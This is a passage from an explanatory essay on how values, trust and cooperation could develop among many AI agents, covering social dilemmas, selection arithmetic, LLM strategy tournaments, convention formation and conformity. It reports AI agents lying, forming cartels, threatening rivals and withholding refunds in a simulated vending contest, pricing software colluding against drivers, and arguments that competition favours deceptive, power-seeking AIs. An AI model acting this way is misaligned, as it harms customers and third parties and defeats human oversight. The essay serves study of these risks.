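# How values, trust and cooperation could develop among many powerful AI agents

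## Many AI agents, their values and the problem of cooperation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Much of the thinking about advanced AI concerns what philosophers often call a singleton, a single AI so powerful that no other agent or coalition of agents can check it. The alternative is a many-agent, or multipolar, world, in which many capable AI agents coexist and none is more powerful than all the others combined.

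Whether there is one dominant AI or many agents matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The outcome with a single dominant AI depends almost entirely on its goals. When there are many agents, it also depends on how they interact, including who trades with whom, which agents get copied and whether they keep their promises. A group can produce a result that none of its members aimed for. It can also restrain a badly made member, whereas nobody could restrain a single dominant AI.

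Counting agents is difficult because software is easy to copy and the copies may behave very alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave a new branch of the code the same name. A million copies that make the same choice at the same moment are closer to a single dominant AI than a million independent agents would be.

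Agents already work in groups, some of which serve a single owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that some programming tools come with a team of agents that share a task list and message each other, and that OpenAI used a large number of agents together for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the interactive working hours of agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, outnumbered those of its employees six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

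Other agents meet while acting for different people. Paliskara and colleagues' examples include a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents fill one group cart, and OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent that works in a space shared with teammates. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees haggled over real belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to their owners for approval. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect such dealings to grow into a vast economic layer, open to the human economy and too fast for people to oversee directly. Today's agents do not yet form a many-agent world in the full sense, because people still own them and can usually switch them off.

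### What it means for an AI to have a value

Here, an AI agent has a value if it has a stable disposition that shows in its choices. An agent values honesty if it keeps telling the truth across many situations, including those where a lie would finish the task sooner and nobody has mentioned honesty. This definition leaves open whether the agent feels anything, but it requires more than knowledge. A model can write a good essay on fairness and then divide things unfairly. Similarly, Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models lacked a disposition to act on this without prompting.

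An AI agent's goals can be more or less stable across contexts. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a goal that appears only in certain contexts, such as a strong drive for reward, can also be dangerous, because many instances in the same context may adopt it at once.

Such dispositions can come from the text developers first train a model on, the later training that shapes its conduct, the instructions and context it receives while working, and selection among systems.

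A language model first learns to predict vast amounts of mostly human writing. In doing so, it learns how people bargain, forgive and take revenge, and it can pick up the same tendencies itself. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking (the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss) as dispositions that developers might weaken by changing the data or the training.

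Later training rewards some answers and actions over others, which can instil behaviour that nobody intended. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and withheld refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model that did not receive such training. This is fairly good evidence that the training caused the behaviour, though Anderson's account does not separate the effects of the two kinds.

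Instructions and context shape the behavior that training leaves open. An instruction rarely states everything its author cares about. In Anthropic's example, someone who types "buy me new shoes" also cares about size, price and delivery date, and the agent has to work out the rest. Instructions affect some aspects of behavior more than others. In Project Deal, one participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so. However, instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once the researchers had allowed for the higher asking prices those participants set. The choice of model did matter. For the same item, agents on the stronger of two Claude models got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more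 controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Prices reflect an agent's skill as well as its disposition, so neither experiment rules out that instructions change an agent's aims. Instructions greatly changed agents' behavior in another study, in which Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic with a full calendar and gave each patient a separate agent. When they told the agents not to offer urgent patients anything less than a same-day visit, and added two less important instructions, one model's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

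In selection, types that are copied more often become more common, even if no single agent changes. If customers keep the agents that earn the most and drop the others, the remaining agents will tend to have whatever dispositions earned the money, even if no developer chose them. When strategies or habits spread by imitation instead of inheritance, the process is cultural evolution. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to favour agents that act and adapt on their own over systems that keep a human in the loop.

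Agents also hold values for different reasons. An intrinsic value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps reach another goal. For example, a purchasing agent might always pay its suppliers on time. If it values punctual payment only instrumentally, because reliable customers get better prices, it no longer has that reason on the last order before its owner closes the business. If it values punctual payment intrinsically, it still pays on time for that order. The two agents would behave the same way through years of ordinary trading, so an observer could tell them apart only in a case where paying on time no longer brought a reward. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether cooperative AI agents would still cooperate with people who had little left to offer them.

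### Two games in which selfishness pays

Game theorists study the problem of cooperation through social dilemmas, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, or "defecting", but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. Suppose two agents have agreed to exchange data, and each can send either the real data or junk:

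| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A earns an average of 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* by defecting, a difference of 1 + *p*. B can reason the same way, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A promise made beforehand does not help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

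The order of the payoffs (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) matters more than their exact values. A further condition is usually that steady cooperation over two rounds must earn each player more (3 + 3 = 6) than taking turns exploiting each other (5 + 0 = 5). The case for defection assumes that the players meet only once and that neither player's choice is a clue to the other's. Repeated play removes the first assumption, and the second is doubtful when both agents run on the same model.

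For larger groups the standard model is the public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with an amount *e* and puts some part of it, *c*, into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *r*, and all players then share it equally, whatever they put in. Player *i* ends up with

*πᵢ* = *e* − *cᵢ* + (*r*/*n*) × (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*)

where *r* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*. Take four agents with 10 units each and a factor of 2. If all of them put in everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each agent gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But if three contribute everything and the fourth holds back, the pot of 30 becomes 60, each share is 15, and the fourth agent has 25 because it also kept its own 10.

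The formula shows why an agent does better by holding back. An agent that puts one unit in the pot gets back *r*/*n*, here half a unit, so it loses half a unit no matter what the others do. The group as a whole gets two units for each one given. Cooperation is harder in larger groups if *r* stays the same, because among 100 agents the giver would get back only 0.02 of each unit. A fishery or a shared computing budget has much the same structure, except that agents cooperate by limiting what they take instead of by contributing.

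This result assumes that the players are selfish, and agents with different values may not face a dilemma at all. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma counts the other's payoff as fully as its own. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 2. Cooperating is now better in both cases. The agents don't have to be fully impartial, since any weight *w* above two-thirds on the other's payoff makes 3 + 3*w* greater than 5.

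### How groups of AI agents go wrong

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together among agents that share a goal. In one test, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this special training. Pulling over to a particular side is a convention, a shared choice among options that work equally well as long as everyone picks the same one. A norm is broader. It is a group's shared expectation about how members should act, maintained by imitation,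 approval or punishment. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others.

They are less hopeful about conflict. They define it broadly, as any result that could have been better for at least one agent and worse for none, when the agents' goals differ but partly overlap. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection counts as conflict. The outcome where one agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing doesn't count, so a group can avoid conflict in this sense and still be grossly unfair. Their example is GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations in which agents share a resource such as a fishing lake or a pasture. Even the best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

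Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt self-adjusting pricing software widely in 2017, and in markets with two competitors it raised profit margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude. For the stations, this is mutual cooperation, the outcome in the table where each side gets 3, but the table leaves out the drivers who pay for it.

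These failures persist in newer systems. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) identifies examples of all three in Anthropic's 2026 experiments with Claude agents. Training against all three at once is difficult. Anderson argues that agents which readily defer to a group coordinate well but may also join in collusion, while agents hardened against exploitation may be quicker to escalate a dispute. Aligning each agent with its own user does not solve the problem either, because faithful agents will carry on their users' disagreements. A group may also settle on behaviour that its members would not favour if asked individually, and tests of one agent at a time can miss this collective misalignment.

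Three questions follow. The first is how values and cooperation form among AI agents, which could happen through competition, imitation, or indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. The second is what long-run futures could result, from stable cooperation to the loss of human control. The third is whether values that recur across animal species help with alignment. Some similarities between species are homologies, inherited from a common ancestor. Others come from convergent evolution, in which a similar trait appears separately in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Convergent traits give more reason to think that a very different kind of agent might develop similar values. Even if AI agents did, they might cooperate with one another and leave people in the same position as the German drivers.

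## How competition decides which values survive

Selection happens when agents differ and some kinds are copied more often than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that AI agents already meet these conditions. They run on different models, with different instructions and tools. Customers choose agents that other customers use, and developers base new versions on the agents that sold. Selection doesn't require agents to copy themselves or want to spread.

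### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose many businesses use AI agents to keep their books. A careful agent checks every invoice against the bank statement. One agent in a hundred skips the check, which makes it quicker and cheaper, and so the number of these corner-cutting agents grows 5% faster per cycle than the number of careful ones. A cycle here is one round in which businesses decide which agent to use next. If *p* is the corner-cutters' share and *s* is their advantage, their share in the next cycle is

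*p′* = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents grows by a factor of 1.05 every cycle. It starts at 1 to 99, so it has to grow 99-fold to reach 1 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 cycles.

| Cycle | Corner-cutters' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 49 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 139 | 90% |
| 188 | 99% |

For the first 49 cycles, the corner-cutters seem like a minor problem, although their advantage is the same throughout. They make up half the market in under two years if businesses choose again every week, but this takes most of a century if businesses choose once a year. With an advantage of 1% instead of 5%, reaching half the market takes about 462 cycles.

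Customers can reverse the outcome if they can tell the two types apart. If they catch and drop more than about 4.8% of the corner-cutters in each cycle (1 − 1/1.05), the corner-cutting type starts to shrink.

The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays at 5%. It might shrink as corner-cutters spread, for instance because tax authorities start to look harder at everyone's books. If the advantage is 0.05 − 0.10*p*, where *p* is the corner-cutters' share of the market, it is 4.9% at a share of 1%, 2.5% at one quarter and zero at one half. At three quarters, corner-cutters would grow 2.5% more slowly than careful agents, and their share would fall. The mix therefore settles at half and half from either direction. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's success depends on how common it is.

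The point at which corner-cutters stop spreading depends on how quickly their advantage shrinks as their market share, *p*, grows. If the advantage is 0.05 − 0.06*p*, they settle at 83% of the market. If it is 0.05 − 0.04*p*, the advantage never reaches zero and they take over the whole market. All these cases look much alike in the early cycles, so the early growth of a harmful type is poor evidence about whether that growth will stop.

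### The argument that competition strips values away

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children, and Alexander uses his name for destructive competition. He describes people competing for one thing, such as profit. One of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they all care about. Those who make the sacrifice do better, and the others have to follow or drop out. Once everyone has made it, nobody is still ahead and the thing they gave up is gone. In an arms race, for example, every country spends more on weapons and none ends up safer.

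If quicker, less careful bookkeeping agents had a constant advantage over careful ones, they would also replace them completely. Once the last careful agent was gone, the benefit of being quicker than the careful ones would disappear too, and businesses would be left with worse books. This could happen even if no business or developer wanted it, as long as each preferred the cheaper agent when choosing.

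Alexander says this process has been held back so far partly by spare resources, which let people keep habits that give them no competitive advantage. Physical limits also help, since an employer who gave workers no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them. People can also coordinate through laws and agreements. Alexander expects technology to weaken these protections. AI agents illustrate the worry, because they need no sleep and developers can copy them until the copies use up any spare resources. He proposes escaping the many-agent world through a "Gardener", a single dominant AI powerful enough to hold competition in check on behalf of human values.

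The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He was concerned with activities that people value for their own sake but that may not help them survive, such as humour, play and art. Artificial minds that spent all their time on productive work might crowd out those that did not. Competition could even favour minds without conscious experience, if consciousness used resources without being needed for the work. Bostrom also thought that preventing this might require a singleton.

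*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument directly to AI systems. Hendrycks argues that competition will tend to make companies and armed forces adopt agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He also argues that species that are altruistic towards other species usually lose out to selfish ones, and that the same could happen between AIs and people.

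*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, whose section on evolution draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI that automates a job and puts many people out of work is selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of humans. So is an AI that helps people build a smarter successor whose workings they understand less well. The definition is broad enough that a mechanical loom would also count as selfish. This breadth makes some sense, because selection depends on a trait's effects and not on the motive behind it. But it also means that selfish AIs could spread without any of them having hostile values.

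The general argument shows which way competition pushes, and it applies only to values that put an agent at a disadvantage. Competition would not remove a bookkeeping agent's fondness for polite greetings if greetings took no time and customers did not care. Even for values that are a disadvantage, the arithmetic above allows very different outcomes. It follows that all of them disappear only if we assume that the advantage of dropping them never fades, that nobody detects and punishes the change, and that competition goes on for long enough.

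### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputed the first of these assumptions in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Millidge began with the enormous variety of plankton in the sea. Plankton compete intensely, live on the same sunlight, and inhabit water that is much the same everywhere. If competition made everything alike, one kind of super-plankton should have replaced all the others long ago.

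Millidge gives several reasons for this. Returns usually diminish, so a species that is already very good at one thing gains little by getting better at it. An organism also has limited energy and cannot use the same energy for both growth and defence, which favours specialists. Each species also creates openings for others. In the bookkeeping market, the spread of careless agents would create work for agents that find and repair mistakes. Finally, the more common a type becomes, the more its rivals gain by adapting to counter it, which is called frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is winning.

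These are good reasons to doubt that competition would produce a single kind of agent. They are weaker reasons to think that good values would survive, since a market could hold many kinds of agent without any of them being honest. Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values, and therefore adds an argument about people. Humans also evolved under harsh competition, and they are often kind. Individuals who cooperate form groups, and groups beat individuals who fight alone. Kindness and affection help hold these groups together, while anger at cheats protects them from exploitation. Millidge argues that if competition could produce creatures like us, a theory in which it destroys everything of value must be wrong somewhere.

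Alexander thinks spare resources give values room to survive, but Millidge thinks that when spare resources ease the pressure to compete, traits mostly drift at random towards things that neither help survival nor matter to anyone.

One commenter on the published transcript cited the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea of "deep atheism" and argued that no natural force systematically produces goodness. The commenter agreed with Millidge that slack is not such a force, but thought competition is not one either. Millidge mostly accepted this. He claimed that competition can produce goodness in some circumstances, and that it did so in human evolution. He thought many competitive systems might end up cooperating, but added that this cooperation need not involve humans or values that people would call good. The talk lists conditions under which human-like values might evolve, such as roughly equal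 power, and a later section discusses them.

Humans developed under competition and are still capable of kindness, so competition does not always destroy value. This does not show how often competition leads to kindness. People also judge human values by standards that the same process gave them, so they were always likely to approve of those values.

The comparison with species is also imperfect because a plankton species cannot turn into a different one when an opening appears. One commenter pointed out that an AI that obtains more chips can run more copies of itself and use them to pursue more resources. Another guessed that one large general-purpose model performs better than many small specialised ones for the same training cost. If so, copies of one model could fill many niches, and they might all share a single set of values despite doing a wide variety of jobs.

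### A tournament with 12 agents

Two experiments from 2026 put AI-written strategies under selection. The more encouraging is a tournament study by Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026). It uses newer models to repeat a test that Richard Willis and others devised in 2025. The models are Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each model in this study writes complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rather than choosing move by move. It describes them in ordinary language and then turns them into computer programs. It writes 25 aggressive strategies, 25 cooperative ones and 25 neutral ones. Zúñiga Bolívar asked for them in three ways: in plain game-theory terms, through a disguised story such as a trade negotiation, and by having the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. With four models, this makes 12 combinations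 of model and prompt.

The programs then play matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs from the earlier data-exchange example (5, 3, 1 and 0). Their scores feed into a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. At each step the process copies one of 12 agents, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until all 12 have the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each condition. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share of the population, which is 33% for four agents out of 12 and 67% for eight.

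When the cooperative, neutral and aggressive attitudes started with four agents each, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Many of the cooperative leads were also narrow, but the order of these two attitudes matters less than how poorly the aggressive one did, because neutral strategies mostly cooperate with cooperative ones. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs, always below the 33% expected from chance.

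The reason is how much each kind of strategy earned. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, written from the plain prompt, earned between 1.0 and 1.1 points a round against every kind of opponent. Its cooperative strategies also earned about 1.1 against aggressors, but 3.0 against each other and 2.9 against neutral strategies. They did this well because they cooperated with aggressors in under 3% of rounds, so aggressors could not keep collecting the 5 points for exploiting a cooperator.

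This protection depends on agents reading each other's moves correctly. In a noisy version of the test, every move had a 10% chance of flipping, so an agent sometimes defected when its program called for cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that strategies that answer each move in kind need clear signals, and that one accidental defection can start a cycle of retaliation between two cooperators. In the hardest condition, with noise and eight aggressors among the 12 agents, aggressors won 52% to 77% of runs. The study's text reports two combinations above the 67% baseline, which matches the aggressors' share of the agents. Its full results include a third, at 70%, but that is within sampling error of the baseline. Most of the others were only slightly below it. In this condition, selection barely held the aggressors back, though it did not clearly favor them.

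A later study of four Chinese models found similar results. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the first study, each developer's model had written the code for its own strategies, so apparent differences in attitude could have been differences in programming skill. This time GPT-5.4 Mini wrote all the code. The cooperative attitude led in six of 12 combinations, and in nine when DeepSeek V4 re-coded a sample of the strategies. All the reversals were between cooperative and neutral attitudes that had been nearly level. Without noise, aggressors never led from an equal start, though with noise they led in about half of the combinations.

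The averages below, taken over the 12 combinations in each study, show how closely the results agree.

| Starting population | Expected by chance | Aggressors' wins, Western models | Aggressors' wins, Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no noise | 33% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Equal numbers, noise | 33% | 28.8% | 34.9% |
| Aggressive majority, no noise | 67% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Aggressive majority, noise | 67% | 64.5% | 68.2% |

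Individual models differed much more than these averages did. With an aggressive majority, no noise and the plain prompt, aggressors won 17% of runs with Kimi's strategies and 45% with GLM's. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that cooperative tendencies vary by laboratory rather than by country.

The Zúñiga Bolívar results suggest that part of the cooperators' success came from the models' poor first attempts at aggression, an advantage that could shrink as models improve. In all four Western models, the prompt that had the model criticise and rewrite its strategies narrowed the gap in earnings between aggressors and cooperators. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61%. Their share of wins rose from 12% to 59% when aggressors were in the majority and there was no noise.

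In both tournaments, the researcher assigned the attitudes and fixed the strategies in advance, so no new attitudes could arise. The results show which of the three types spreads, but not what values agents would develop over a long period of competition.

### Larger groups and selfish assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more pessimistic result. The paper is about situations such as many people's assistants using one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can take as much capacity as possible for its user or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone. The assistants do not know each other and cannot talk.

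Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games of this kind, again in words first and then in code. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" to ask for a strategy that served the group, and the other half asked for one that served the agent itself. The first game is the public goods game. In the second, the collective risk game, a disaster strikes unless at least half of the group contributes to preventing it. In the third, agents harvest a shared resource that regrows only if enough of it is left. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and after each round an agent learns how many others cooperated but not which ones.

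Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and its attitude. In every generation, the assistants play in random groups of either four or 64. Each user then picks another user at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how much better the other user did on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a more successful one at most 73% of the time, so the pressure in any one generation is mild, but it builds up over 2,000 generations, as the corner-cutters' 5% did. Occasional random changes keep every type available.

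The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
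| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The public goods game shows most clearly why group size matters. The pot doubles each contribution, as in the earlier example, so an agent that contributes one unit in a group of four gets half of it back and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, and loses about 0.97, because almost all of the gain goes to others.

Contributing lowers an assistant's own payoff in small groups too, so that loss cannot fully explain the effect of group size. Willis and colleagues think small groups help because some will, by chance, contain only group-minded assistants. Those groups do very well, and other users copy them. If half of all users are group-minded, a random group of four is entirely group-minded about one time in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in 10 quintillion, so nearly every large group is mixed. This mechanism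 works only if strategies respond to what others do. Even in groups of four, assistants that always contributed would earn an average of 0.5 less per round than assistants that never did.

Selfish prompts sometimes led to good results in small groups. In the shared resource game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with a selfish prompt. Gemini's selfish strategies preserved the resource fairly well in groups of four. In the collective risk game, by contrast, the group-minded strategies contributed more than needed. A selfish assistant could then keep its unit and still be safe, which made selfishness attractive even in small groups.

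When Willis and colleagues had each assistant play 16 games per generation instead of four, the results barely changed. Varying the pressure to copy success changed the exact shares, but larger groups were still riskier. They present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, because real users have habits, loyalties and switching costs that the simulation leaves out.

### Why the two results differ

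Zúñiga Bolívar noticed the conflict with this study and left open whether the method of selection or the size of the population explains it. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the length of the games and the wording of the attitudes. A direct test would have to vary all these factors one at a time.

The evidence so far suggests that the structure of the game affects the outcome more than the model does. GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both studies. In the tournament, it produced the highest rate of cooperative wins, 70%, with the rewritten strategies. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users with GPT-5.4 Mini and a selfish prompt made up 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective risk game. The model itself is unlikely to explain such different outcomes. Within the simulation, changing only the group size also reduced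 the share of group-minded users in all three games.

In a two-player game, a cooperator can respond to a defector by no longer cooperating, and only the defector suffers. The cooperative strategies in the tournament used this response to hold aggressors to about 1 point a round while earning 3 from each other. In a group of 64, an assistant that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free riders, and it cannot see who the free riders are. If 32 of the 64 contribute, each contributor ends the round with 1 unit and each free rider with 2, so users who copy whoever does best will copy the free riders.

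Real AI agents will face both kinds of situation. Two companies' agents that negotiate every month are in something like the tournament. The other situation has already occurred in a crude form. Willis and colleagues mention programs collecting training data for language models that sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down. For large groups, they recommend adding what their simulation lacked, such as reputations, communication channels or limits on what agents can do. Their simulated users also copied only what worked well, but people often copy whatever is common or approved of around them, and AI agents may do the same.

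## How agents take on norms from one another

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while the model works, but the text it reads before each answer changes. When that text includes what other agents have said or done, it can alter what the agent does, and other agents can then read what it did. So a group's behaviour can change without anyone retraining or replacing its members.

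### How a convention forms

The simplest demonstration is the naming game, which researchers had previously played with human volunteers. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) played it with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same large language model (LLM). At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. If they chose the same letter, both gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters and was told to maximise its own points. The instructions did not mention a wider group, so no agent was trying to bring everyone into agreement.

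The groups still settled on a single letter. This took about fifteen rounds of pairings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of the three Llama models, and longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. The agents mostly repeated what had worked. In a version with two letters, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if their first encounter was a match and switched 97.3% of the time if it was a mismatch. Once a letter gets slightly ahead by luck, it produces more matches, so more agents stick with it and it gets further ahead.

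Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, so luck alone doesn't explain which letter won. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents already strongly preferred it. When the choice was limited to ten letters that didn't include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

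Ashery and colleagues traced the source of such a bias in Llama 3.1 agents that could choose only the letters Q and M. Agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. By their third encounter, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to a mixed record. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. Each agent therefore carries the bias, but only in its reactions to certain histories. An agent tested without those histories looks neutral.

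A settled convention lasts indefinitely if nothing disturbs it. Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which used the other letter every time regardless of the result. With enough of them, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% in Llama 3 groups to 67% in Llama 2 groups. Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. A convention was also harder to overturn if it used the letter the group would more often choose from scratch, and Llama 3.1 groups that began on the less favored letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

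### How group size changes the outcome

The number of agents can also determine which convention a group adopts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They used words with a social meaning, such as "her" and "his", because language models often treat such words unequally. They then used the measured probabilities to simulate groups with far more agents than they could have run directly.

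Interaction among agents could amplify, create or reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o agents began with no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all.

A few chance matches at the start can decide which word a small group adopts, but in a large group such accidents largely cancel out, and a slight but consistent bias in the agents' reactions decides the result. Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. That size varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten copies of an agent and sees mixed outcomes could therefore find that a thousand copies all do the same thing.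 The developer would also find it hard to predict what they will do, because models that look alike individually can diverge in groups. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

Flint and colleagues call these results collective misalignment, but they do not claim that one word is better than the other by human standards.

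In both studies the agents earned points for matching, so it is not very surprising that they ended up matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues more broadly that such experiments show language models can sustain norms, but not what the models treat as being at stake when no experimenter tells them. A test without points comes closer to showing that.

### When the majority outweighs a model's own leaning

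In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), agents gain nothing by agreeing. The experiments use nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from "rehabilitative justice" against "punitive justice" to cats against dogs. In a typical group of 50 agents, one agent at a time sees a list of all the others' opinions and states which of the two it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps and does not see its own previous answer.

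Call the opinions A and B. The state of the group is *m*, the number of agents holding A minus the number holding B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. For almost all the models and opinions, the chance that an agent picks A closely followed one formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh *β*(*m* + *h*) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. *β* measures conformity. If it is zero, the agent picks at random, and the larger it is, the more sharply the agent follows the majority. *h* is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. Conformity reinforces this leaning when the majority holds the opinion the model favours, and opposes it when the majority does not.

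Suppose the model leans towards A but most of the group holds B. Whether most of the group can stay with B depends on how likely the next agent is to pick A. A's share tends to grow if this probability is higher than its current share, and to shrink if it is lower. The table shows the results for *β* = 2 with a weak and a stronger leaning.

| Share of the group holding A | Chance the next agent picks A, *h* = 0.1 | Chance the next agent picks A, *h* = 0.3 |
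|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% |

With the stronger leaning, the chance is above the current share in every row, so the group returns to A even when only one agent in 20 still holds it. With the weaker leaning, the group goes to A if it starts evenly split, but if only 30% hold A at the start, that share falls and settles at 3% or 4%. The tipping point is at about 40%.

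The boundary between these two kinds of group follows from the same formula. An agent that picks A with probability *P* contributes 2*P* − 1 to *m* on average, and this equals tanh *β*(*m* + *h*). The group stops drifting when

*m* = tanh *β*(*m* + *h*)

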